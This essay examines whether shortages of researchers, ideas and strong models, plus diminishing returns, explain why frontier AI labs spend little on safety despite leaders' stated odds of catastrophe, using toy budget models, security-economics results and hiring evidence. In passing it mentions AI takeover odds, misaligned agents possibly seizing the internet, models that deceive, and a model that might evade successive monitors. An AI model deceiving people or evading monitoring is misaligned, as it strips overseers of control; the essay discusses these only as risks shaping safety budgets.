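# Talent limits and diminishing returns as explanations for low AI safety spending

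## The argument and the gap it tries to explain

AI safety is the field that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody gave them. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Much of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies also do capability research, which makes models more capable rather than safer.

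Several lab leaders have said publicly that advanced AI has a substantial chance of ending in disaster, yet their companies appear to spend little on preventing it. One explanation is that the leaders do not mean what they say. A more charitable one is that safety research lacks people, ideas and suitable models to study, rather than money, so a bigger budget would buy little extra safety. If so, a leader could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still run a small safety budget.

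"Safety spending" can mean money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models). The distinction matters because a lab with billions of dollars can still be short of staff or compute.

### The stated odds

At a Washington summit on September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, Elon Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still gave Amodei's figure as 25 percent and listed Musk's as high as 20 percent.

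Other leaders avoid numbers. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to give one in July 2026 (TMZ, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*). In September he named two ways that AI progress "could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*) and said that development should go slower than it otherwise could (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind called the odds of extinction "not zero" without giving a number (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

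People close to the technical work can be blunter about AI risk than their executives. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, told an audience in November 2026 that there was "maybe" a 20 percent chance of misaligned AI ending normal life within a year. He compared the odds of an AI takeover to a coin flip if development proceeds as fast as possible.

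These figures describe different events over different periods. "Really, really badly" covers more than extinction, and it is unclear what Musk would count as going bad. Axios adds that a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. Even so, someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 1 percent or 30 percent has roughly as much reason to pay for protection as someone who is sure it lies in the middle.

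Amodei also rejects the idea that the 25 percent figure is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes turning away, early in his career, from the view that AI development is a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster. He writes that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. Someone who thought the risk was fixed would have no reason to spend anything on safety, but Amodei thinks effort can change it, so it is fair to ask why there is not more effort.

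Some journalists have doubted that people who warn about AI risk believe their own warnings. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argued that Christiano's actions undermine his stated view, since a man who believed it would surely be trying to shut the machines down. Wilkins was writing about a career rather than a budget, but inferring disbelief from low safety spending follows the same reasoning.

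### What the labs disclose about safety spending

Although the odds are on record, most of the spending is not. As far as public documents show, no frontier lab publishes an annual safety budget in dollars or routinely reports how it uses compute. In November 2026, Lifland (2026) was still proposing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that labs start reporting their compute use, with safety research as a separate category and outside auditors to check the reports.

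The closest thing to a budget figure is Anthropic's breakdown of its compute, which it released in September 2026 as part of a set of internal metrics, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers a single week, comes without a dollar total, and leaves out pay. A team that mostly designs tests and reads transcripts may spend a lot on salaries and little on compute, so safety's share of the payroll could be much higher than 6 percent, though it could also be lower.

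Amodei (2026) gives a more generous description in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that Anthropic has always put "a substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. These efforts include much more than research compute, so his description does not contradict the 6 percent figure, but it also does not help estimate the budget.

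Other stand-ins are weaker:

- Staff counts. Anthropic says that "hundreds of people" there work on safeguards. The phrase follows a list of dangers that includes surveillance, cyberattacks and misinformation, so alignment researchers are presumably only some of them.
- Pledges. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute for alignment is the famous case, and a promise is not a record of spending.
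- Publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses the safety share of labs' published research as a proxy, with the caveat that the share can fall merely because capability teams have become more vocal.

Safety spending is hard to measure partly because nobody has a clean line between safety and other work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is alignment work, and it also makes a better product. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps safety research in-house because of this overlap between public benefit and commercial value. The announcement gives a figure of $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, but gives no figure for safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that regulators could apply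 to compute. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and chose to err on the side of calling work "capabilities". A lab that erred the other way could honestly report a much larger safety effort from the same activities.

A shortage of cash does not seem to explain low AI safety spending. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. He also counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments and expects the company to need more. Anthropic could therefore pay for many more safety researchers now, if they exist, though its computing power may be much more limited. A duty to shareholders is not a sufficient explanation either. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a public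 benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose.

Most of this detail concerns Anthropic because Anthropic has disclosed it. If another lab hasn't disclosed its budget, that is no evidence that the budget is larger or smaller. For all the labs, "low" is an inference from limited public information, and it means low relative to what the odds seem to justify.

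### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the defence runs as follows.

1. A rational budget depends on what extra money buys.
2. The supply of researchers, the supply of ideas and access to strong models limit progress in safety.
3. Money cannot relax those limits quickly.
4. So a low safety budget is compatible with a sincere high estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

The argument starts from a standard economic premise. The value of a given reduction in a danger depends on the size of the danger, but the amount worth spending also depends on how much reduction the next dollar will buy, which economists call the marginal return. Suppose a woman who lives beside a river thinks her house has a one-in-four chance of flooding this winter, and the only shop in town has ten sandbags left. She buys all ten, and her spending is small even though she takes the risk seriously. Returns usually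 fall gradually instead of stopping at a fixed limit. Under these diminishing returns, each further unit of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before. The economist Charles Jones has built a formal model of AI risk spending on this trade-off, and few people would dispute the principle.

According to Premise 2, safety research has a binding constraint, an input whose shortage currently limits output so much that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The candidates are researchers, ideas and access to strong models. A shortage of researchers is always a shortage at a given rate of pay, and may shrink if pay rises. A shortage of ideas may persist however many people a lab hires. Academics need a company's permission to access strong models. A frontier lab trains the models itself, so for a lab this limit can only be that the best existing models are still too weak to teach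 researchers much, or that it has no computing power to spare for studying them.

The argument depends mostly on the word "quickly" in premise 3. Money can eventually produce more safety researchers by paying for doctorates, fellowships and years of supervised work. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the danger arrives. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. On that schedule, a new doctoral student would finish training too late to help. But Musk gave his odds in 2024 and Amodei gave his in 2025, and money may well lift a limit in three years that it cannot lift in six months. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason not to triple a budget this winter than as an excuse for small budgets in earlier years, when the same people already had the same fears.

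The sandbag analogy also leaves out the possibility that the woman by the river could move. Premises 1 to 3 concern the return on safety spending and don't address how fast a lab should pursue capability research in the meantime. Even if the argument were sound, it would explain a lab's safety spending but not its capability spending.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 4, the weak conclusion, is that a leader can sincerely hold a high estimate while keeping a small budget, so an observer who knows only those two facts cannot deduce that the estimate is fake. This does not make sincerity likely, because an insincere leader might set the same budget. The conclusion also does not require the middle premises to be true, since a leader who reasonably believes that more money would be wasted is sincere even if mistaken.

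The strong conclusion is that labs already spend about the right amount on safety and that spending more would achieve almost nothing. People easily move from the weak claim to this one, but it needs far more support. The limits must be real and must already apply at labs' current level of spending. They must also hold for compute and staff as well as money, because a lab can move chips and engineers between projects without hiring anyone.

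*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how much could depend on that last condition. In the model, a lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from later, stronger models. Moving compute from customers to safety research early in the period reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent, or from 75 percent to 51 percent when the starting risk is higher. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research.

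If the real world resembles that model, the strong conclusion is badly wrong, at least for compute. But Gan assumes that extra safety compute produces useful safety knowledge, which is the point in dispute. Somebody who thinks the field is out of ideas will reject that assumption, and the 14 percent figure with it. The result is therefore better evidence of what a lab gives up if premise 2 is false than evidence that premise 2 is false.

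### Who has made the argument

The four steps are familiar separately, but their order and their application to a lab's own budget are a reconstruction. The claim that safety work lacks people more than money has circulated for years among the charities that fund it. It does not automatically apply to labs, because a lab owns the models and sets the salaries, unlike a charity that cannot find enough good applicants.

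Among lab leaders, Amodei has come closest to this argument, though he was writing about time rather than money. He writes that a pause in AI development made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he likens studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Replacing "time" with "money" in his argument gives a clear instance of premise 2, that more resources for alignment would have achieved little before strong models existed. Amodei does not make that substitution himself, and he does not discuss hiring there.

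He also thinks the situation has reversed. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument would excuse a small safety budget in 2023 but count against one now. He still asks mainly for time, however, and says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough unless capability research also slows down. One could therefore still defend low spending on the grounds that time is the scarce input and money cannot buy more of it. But in the same essay he promises a push to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment at Anthropic, which would be odd if he thought further effort would achieve almost nothing.

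Hubinger's remarks can support either side. Axios reports that, besides giving his odds, he said Anthropic still has no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A defender of small budgets can take this as a sign that safety work is limited by a lack of ideas, since it is hard to fund a plan that does not exist. A critic can answer that when nobody knows which approach will work, it makes sense to fund many attempts at once.

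## Why the best budget depends on marginal returns

Premise 1 says that a rational budget depends on what extra money buys. For example, once a shop runs out of sandbags, a larger budget buys no more of them there. In a small mathematical model where returns fall gradually, the rational budget changes much less than a person's stated odds do. "Spending" here means money, although a lab could treat staff time or compute the same way by pricing it.

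### A toy model

Suppose a decision-maker thinks that, with no safety spending at all, the odds of catastrophe would be d₀. Money can remove a fraction f of that risk and cannot touch the rest. After x dollars of spending, the risk is

d(x) = d₀ · [(1 − f) + f · e^(−x/k)]

The number k determines how quickly spending reduces risk. Each additional k dollars removes about 63 percent of the remaining removable risk, so the first dollars remove nearly all of it if k is small, while even large sums remove little if k is large.

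Now let L be the loss from a catastrophe, in dollars. A sensible spender picks the x that makes the expected loss plus the spending as small as possible:

d(x) · L + x

One more dollar is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. The cut from the next dollar, which is the marginal return, equals (f·d₀·L / k) · e^(−x/k). It is highest at the start and falls from there. The spender should stop when it reaches exactly 1, and solving for x at that point gives

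best budget = k · ln(f·d₀·L / k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and f·d₀·L is the avoidable expected loss, which is the average loss from the removable part of the risk if nobody acts to reduce it. If the avoidable loss is smaller than k, the logarithm is negative. Even the first dollar spent then reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, so the best budget is zero.

The values L = $1 trillion, f = 0.5 and k = $1 billion only illustrate how the formula works, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety. With these values, someone who puts the odds at 1 percent should spend about $1.6 billion. The best budget is $3.9 billion at 10 percent and $4.8 billion at 25 percent, so odds 25 times as high justify a budget only three times as large.

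This is because both people stop spending when 0.1 of a percentage point of removable risk is left. With these numbers, that is when the next dollar stops paying for itself. The less worried person starts with half a percentage point of removable risk and the more worried person with 12.5 points. Each billion dollars removes 63 percent of what remains, so the more worried person spends only $3.2 billion more to reach the same level.

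This makes it hard to infer from a budget what odds the spender believes, because a modest error about the returns leads to a large error about the odds. If k is $1 billion, a budget of $4.8 billion is right for someone who puts the odds at 25 percent, but if k is $2 billion, the same budget is right for someone who puts them at about 4.5 percent.

### Two routes to a small budget

In this model, a small budget can be right even at high odds, for either of two reasons. The first is fast saturation, where early spending works so well that further spending soon adds little. With k at $0.1 billion, the best budget at 25 percent odds is only $0.7 billion. The second is that spending may be too ineffective. Once k passes $125 billion, even the first dollar returns less than it costs, so the best budget is zero.

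The table keeps the odds at 25 percent, L at $1 trillion and f at 0.5, and changes only k.

| k | Best budget | Risk left after spending it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | 12.5% |
| $1 billion | $4.8 billion | 12.6% |
| $10 billion | $25 billion | 13.5% |
| $46 billion | $46 billion | 17.1% |
| $100 billion | $22 billion | 22.5% |
| $120 billion | $4.9 billion | 24.5% |
| $125 billion or more | zero | 25% |

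The rows for $1 billion and $120 billion have almost the same best budget. In the $1 billion row, that budget removes nearly all the risk that money can remove, but in the $120 billion row it removes only half a percentage point. A lab leader who says "we spend a few billion because more wouldn't help" could be describing either case. In the first, the only substantial risk left is risk that no budget could remove. In the second, almost all the danger remains, and anyone who takes it seriously should look for something other than a bigger safety budget.

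The defence built on scarce researchers combines a small k with a small f, so it doesn't fit neatly into either row. The few people who can do the work are soon fully funded, and they can remove only a little of the risk in the time available. If money can remove 2 percent of the risk instead of half, and k is $0.1 billion, the best budget falls to about $0.4 billion and the odds stay at 24.5 percent. This version of the argument best suits a frightened lab leader with a small budget, because it explains why the fear remains after the spending.

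Money can train more researchers over time, so this version holds year after year only if f stays low, even after earlier spending could have raised it.

### A ceiling from computer security

The best budget in the toy model can never exceed about 37 percent of the avoidable expected loss. To see why, call the avoidable loss A and write the best budget as a share of it:

share = (k/A) · ln(A/k)

The share is close to zero when k is tiny and falls back to zero when k equals A. It peaks at 1/e, or 36.8 percent, when k is A divided by e (about 2.718). In the table, A is $125 billion, so the share peaks when k is $46 billion.

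The same fraction has been familiar in the economics of computer security for more than twenty years. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should pay to protect a set of data, given the chance of a breach and the loss if one happens. They studied two families of curves linking spending to the chance of a breach, and in both the best budget stayed below 1/e of the expected loss. For some curves the ceiling was lower, at 25 percent in one common case. They also noted that, for one of the two families, the result still holds when spending cannot reduce part of the risk, the part represented by 1 − f in the toy model.

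Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds for a much wider class of curves, called log-convex. On these curves, each extra dollar removes either the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it or a smaller one. The removable part of the toy model is log-convex because the percentage stays constant. The proof compares the curve with its tangent at the best budget and arrives at z·e^(−z), which is never greater than 1/e.

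Lelarge illustrates log-convexity with a buyer who has a list of protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the chance of disaster by some factor. If the protections work independently, and the buyer takes the best value first and can buy part of a protection, the chance of disaster is a log-convex function of spending. AI safety measures may not be independent, because a model that learned to evade one monitor might well evade the next.

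The ceiling fails for some curves. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases in which the right budget approaches 50 percent of the expected loss, and close to 100 percent if a technical smoothness condition is relaxed. The constructions start from threats that enough money can eliminate entirely. As spending nears that amount, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the small remaining risk, so stopping early is a mistake. If alignment has a definite solution at a finite price, its curve might look more like these than like the toy model's.

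Gordon and Loeb also left catastrophes out on purpose. The firm in their model is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as being as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. They thought this unrealistic for very large losses, and said that the best budget rises as the decision-maker becomes more averse to risk. So 37 percent is not a cap on what anyone should pay to avoid extinction. Nor does it justify a small budget, since 37 percent of a very large expected loss is still a lot of money.

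Their other main result, that a firm's best budget can fall as its data become more vulnerable, is more useful to the defence. In one example, with a potential loss of $400,000, protection is worth buying only when an attack has roughly a 10 to 70 percent chance of succeeding. Below that range the data are already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. In the toy model's terms, k rises as the starting risk approaches certainty.

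Similarly, a person might put the odds of AI catastrophe at 95 percent because they think alignment is close to impossible, and for the same reason consider safety research a poor investment. But this reasoning doesn't apply to everyone with a high estimate. Amodei, for example, believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, which amounts to a high value of f.

### When the odds matter more

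The result that 25 times the odds justify only three times the budget depends on the exponential curve, on which returns fall quickly. Research may not behave that way. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* draws on his earlier argument that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of resources then adds roughly the same benefit.

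Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of safety spending removes one hundredth of the original risk. The marginal return at a budget of x is then about 0.0144·d₀·L / x, and the best budget is 0.0144·d₀·L. If L is $1 trillion, that is $0.14 billion at odds of 1 percent and $3.6 billion at 25 percent. The best budget now rises in proportion to the odds. One of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves gives a result in between. On its simplest curve, the best budget grows a little faster than the square root of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 25 multiplies the best budget by at least five.

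Which curve suits AI safety is a matter of judgement. The exponential curve fits a field that only needs to fund a short list of known fixes, while the logarithmic curve fits one where researchers don't know how hard the central problem is. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence suggests that the logarithmic curve fits better, at least for the part of the risk that worries people most. If so, a lab leader who puts the risk at 25 percent should be spending far more than one who puts it at 1 percent, and the toy model makes the defence of low spending look stronger than it is.

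All the curves so far are also based on the assumption that more money never makes matters worse. But safety money can pay for work that also makes models more capable, and a rushed programme can spread false confidence. A spender who fears either outcome has a reason to hold back that the formula leaves out. Some safety progress may also come without a dedicated budget, and Gan finds that extra safety compute then helps relatively little.

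### What a whole society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses an economic model to apply the same reasoning to a country instead of a company. People in the model divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. They face this risk once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. Jones takes AI development as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

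At the best level of spending, the satisfaction people lose by consuming a little less equals the value of the extra safety. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three terms:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

On the left, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so s / (1 − s) is safety spending relative to consumption. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Premise 1 concerns this term. If money has no effect, the elasticity is zero and so is the best budget, however large the other terms are. The risk is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so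 Jones puts this term at around 180.

Jones models the effect of spending on risk with the same exponential curve as the toy model. In his baseline, the chance of extinction is 1 percent, half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations have no value in the model. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that figure.

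| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk half as large | 8.3% |
| Risk twice as large | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Making money less effective cuts the best share from 15.8 to 7.2 percent. Making it more effective also cuts the best share, to 12.5 percent, because less money then gets more of the work done. Doubling the risk raises the best budget by about half.

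Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the runs the best budget was zero, so spending nothing can be optimal under assumptions Jones considered possible. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones attributes those zeros to a negligible risk or ineffective efforts, and still concludes that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

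### A correction to the model

The sizes of these figures are inconsistent with Jones's own numbers. He values removing the removable half of the baseline risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 percent of a year's GDP. Spending should not exceed the value of the loss it prevents, and the 37 percent ceiling would limit it further, to about 22 percent of a year's GDP.

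The mismatch comes from the units. The March 2025 version of Jones's paper counts ten years of spending towards reducing the risk but charges people for only one, while it measures the value of life in years of consumption. Charging people for all ten years divides the value-of-life term by ten. The best budget then drops to zero at the baseline risk of 1 percent, and would be zero in most of the simulation runs. This check and the corrected figures that follow are the writer's own calculations, not Jones's.

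The correction weakens the argument about lab leaders less than it seems to. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten, so every entry in the table is right for a risk ten times as large as the one Jones attached to it. The best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and 23.2 percent for someone who puts it at 20 percent. Musk and Amodei have given roughly these odds, although their figures cover more than extinction. At a 25 percent risk, with Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best budget is about a quarter of GDP every year.

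Large spending against a 1 percent risk can still make sense, but only if money reduces risk more effectively than Jones's baseline assumes. Spending a full year's GDP would have to remove more than about four-fifths of the removable risk. U.S. GDP is over $31 trillion a year, so this requirement may not be very demanding.

### How bad returns would have to be at 25 percent odds

Jones also gives the condition under which the right budget is zero. It compares the effect of the first dollar with the value of the lives at risk. This is the same test as in the toy model, where the avoidable loss has to be smaller than k. Jones applies it to risks of around 1 percent. The writer's calculation below uses 25 percent and keeps Jones's assumption that half the risk is removable.

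The removable half of the risk is then a 12.5 percent chance of death for everyone. Jones's value of life ten years from now, after discounting, is about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying the two gives an avoidable loss of 15 years' income per person. Under the condition as Jones printed it, zero spending would be right only if spending a full year's GDP removed less than about 0.7 percent of the removable half. If the cost is charged in every year, the threshold rises to about one-fifteenth, or just under 7 percent.

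Even the more lenient threshold implies very bad returns. A country could spend a full year's output on AI safety, and the odds of catastrophe would still be above 24 percent. That is hard to believe, if only because a society willing to spend that much could use some of the money to pay the labs to go slower. But the claim is about average returns over enormous sums, and nobody has tested safety spending on anything like that scale.

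Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers by a different method. They ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to be certain of a good outcome from advanced AI instead of facing a risk of extinction. In their main case, people would give up 87.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over. This case assumes that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, so a great deal is at stake. If growth is 5 percent and people are more impatient, the share is still about 69 percent. To avoid two 1 percent risks, one immediate and one delayed by fifty years, people would give up at least 10 percent.

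Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with actual safety spending, which they describe as close to zero percent of GDP, and conclude that the underinvestment is "colossal". This doesn't follow from the figures alone, because they measure what removing the risk completely would be worth, not whether spending can remove it. A man dying of an incurable disease might give everything he owns for a cure and still be right to spend nothing on the treatments available. To justify a high budget from a high willingness to pay, someone has to show that the next dollar reduces the risk, which defenders of low spending deny.

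### What is left of the defence

Jones's model strongly challenges the claim that safety spending is ineffective, but it barely tests the claim that it saturates quickly. Even in his most favourable runs, it takes spending equal to a full year's GDP to remove 99 percent of the removable risk, which corresponds to a k of nearly $7 trillion in the toy model. None of his simulations represents a small research field that can use only a few billion dollars. The defence based on scarce researchers concerns such a field, so it has to be tested separately.

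The toy model can give a rough estimate of the best budget. If L counts only the value of American lives, at $10 million each for about 340 million people, it comes to $3,400 trillion, though a company would bear only a small part of that loss itself. With the odds still at 25 percent, f at one half and k at $1 billion, the best budget is about $13 billion. That is much less than a quarter of GDP, and less than three times the $4.8 billion that was best when the loss was $1 trillion. When returns saturate quickly, making the loss thousands of times larger raises the best budget by relatively little.

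Still, $13 billion is far more than near-zero spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly grown since, but the figure gives an idea of what near-zero means. For $50 million to have been the right amount on these assumptions, k would have to be under $3 million, which means the first $3 million would have removed most of the risk that money could remove. Even if money could remove only 1 percent of the risk, instead of half, k would still have to be under $4 million.

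So the reasoning in premise 1 is valid. But if we count the loss to society, and the odds of that loss are as high as lab leaders say, near-zero spending is right only if the next dollar does almost nothing, much like a dollar spent at the sandbag shop after the tenth bag was gone. Returns that diminish only gradually would not justify spending so little.

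## Are qualified researchers the scarce input?

People who run AI safety organisations often say they can't find enough good researchers. That complaint can describe several situations, and most of them are reasons to spend more money or to spend it sooner. Yet the most common argument that extra safety funding would achieve almost nothing is that there is nobody left to hire.

### Three kinds of shortage

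A talent constraint is a shortage of people able to do or supervise the work at the pay now offered. Whether raising pay or training more people would reduce the shortage depends on why those people are missing.

In an absolute shortage, nobody can do the work at any pay. For example, perhaps nobody is yet qualified to write a reliable plan for controlling superintelligence. In a pay shortage, capable people exist but want more than the employer offers, like an engineer who would study AI safety if it did not mean giving up company stock. In a training lag, people could learn the work, but it would take them years.

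Each kind of shortage calls for a different budget. In an absolute shortage, money for hiring is wasted until somebody works out how to do the job. In a pay shortage, more money brings in more researchers, though each extra one may cost a lot. With a training lag, money spent today buys little this year but much more in a few years, so a sensible funder starts early. Only an absolute shortage justifies a small budget year after year.

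An unfilled vacancy is consistent with all three. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens when pay rises and at which people are missing.

### What higher pay buys

How much higher pay eases a shortage of researchers depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in available researchers for each 1 percent rise in pay. Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each, and a 10 percent raise would attract only 2 percent more people, an elasticity of 0.2. Pay rises to $330,000, headcount rises to 102, and the payroll grows by $3.66 million. That is $1.83 million for each newcomer, who earns only $330,000, because $3 million of the increase goes to raises for the original 100 researchers.

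The table shows how much depends on the elasticity. It assumes that everyone in the field gets the same pay, starting at $300,000.

| Supply elasticity | Share of a small increase in payroll that goes to higher pay | Extra researchers from doubling the payroll | Cost of adding one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | cannot be done |
| 0.2 | 83% | 12% | $1.8 million |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | $600,000 |
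| 3 | 25% | 68% | $400,000 |

Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for AI safety. The classic evidence from other sciences is Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research and development spending goes to wages, and Goolsbee compared US federal research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers. Wages rose when federal spending rose, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Analysts who had treated all the extra money as extra research had therefore overestimated its effect, perhaps by 30 to 50 percent.

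Some research money ends up as higher pay for researchers, and Goolsbee's result is often quoted as a warning about this. But if an estimate of the effect of research spending is 30 to 50 percent too high, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the estimated effect is real. The loss would have to be much closer to total to justify near-zero safety budgets.

The supply of researchers may be more or less elastic in AI safety than in the sciences Goolsbee studied. AI safety is much smaller than machine learning, and a small field can usually recruit from a large related one without raising wages there much, which suggests a more elastic supply. On the other hand, machine learning employers are heavily funded and can match an offer.

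The elasticity also depends on who is hiring. A single lab can raise its pay and take researchers from other safety organisations, so supply looks plentiful to the lab even though the field has gained nobody. Goolsbee similarly found that federal money raised the cost of scientists for firms that received none of it. If a frontier lab doubled its safety salaries, nonprofits that test its models would have to pay more or lose staff. Recruiting from capability research avoids this problem because it adds to the number of people working on safety.

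Even if the elasticity is very low, hiring more researchers is expensive but possible. In a field of 3,000 researchers paid $300,000 each, with an elasticity of 0.2, attracting 300 more would mean raising everyone's pay to about $483,000. This would cost roughly $690 million more a year, or $2.3 million per newcomer. The annual total is about half of 1 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, as in the earlier toy model, a newcomer would be worth the money if they reduced its probability by 0.00023 of a percentage point a year. An average newcomer might not achieve even that, because the extra people may be less able than current researchers or may have nobody to guide them.

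### The missing supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 people who hire for AI safety work or fund it. Most were team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. The interviewees came from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all the interviews.

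Teichman found that organisations had no shortage of talented juniors wanting to join but lacked senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation with unspent money may still be unable to take on another junior.

This makes employers extremely selective. A new hire whom nobody has time to train must be able to choose problems and work alone from the first week. Employers also can't risk hiring mistakes, so they rely more on the word of trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate than on credentials, interviews or even publications. The quality they find hardest to get is research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance.

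Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run talent programmes for AI safety, report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. There can still be a severe shortage of researchers if "qualified" means able to do good work under supervision and employers have nobody available to supervise new hires.

It also changes the effect of an extra dollar. Money for another junior salary may achieve little, as defenders of small budgets argue. Money that produces another supervisor makes several junior salaries useful, so its return could be high even where the return on ordinary hiring is low.

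Teichman's interviewees distinguished safety research at frontier labs from implementation, which means building safety measures into products without making the products worse at other things. Implementation requires senior software engineers who know the company's systems, and outsiders can't practise it, so labs mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineers. To do more of this work, a lab has to take engineers off other work, but it doesn't have to wait for the field to train anyone.

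The study gives a useful account of how the bottleneck works but is much weaker as a measure of its size. MATS Research describes it as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". MATS chose the organisations using its own view of the field, and does not report how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as the main problem. It also reports no salaries, so readers cannot tell how many more senior researchers would be available at twice the pay. MATS trains researchers and uses the same post to ask for donations, so it benefits when funders believe that trained people are scarce. The finding may still be right. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a later review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, also concluded that senior researchers were the main gap on the technical side. But the review relies heavily on material from MATS, as it acknowledges,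 so it adds less support than a separate survey would.

### METR's unfilled jobs

One safety organisation that reports a shortage of people is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what the newest AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Business Insider visited its office in July 2026. According to a Chinese summary of the resulting article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff and was advertising jobs at up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like a team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money for one but was limited by the supply of people.

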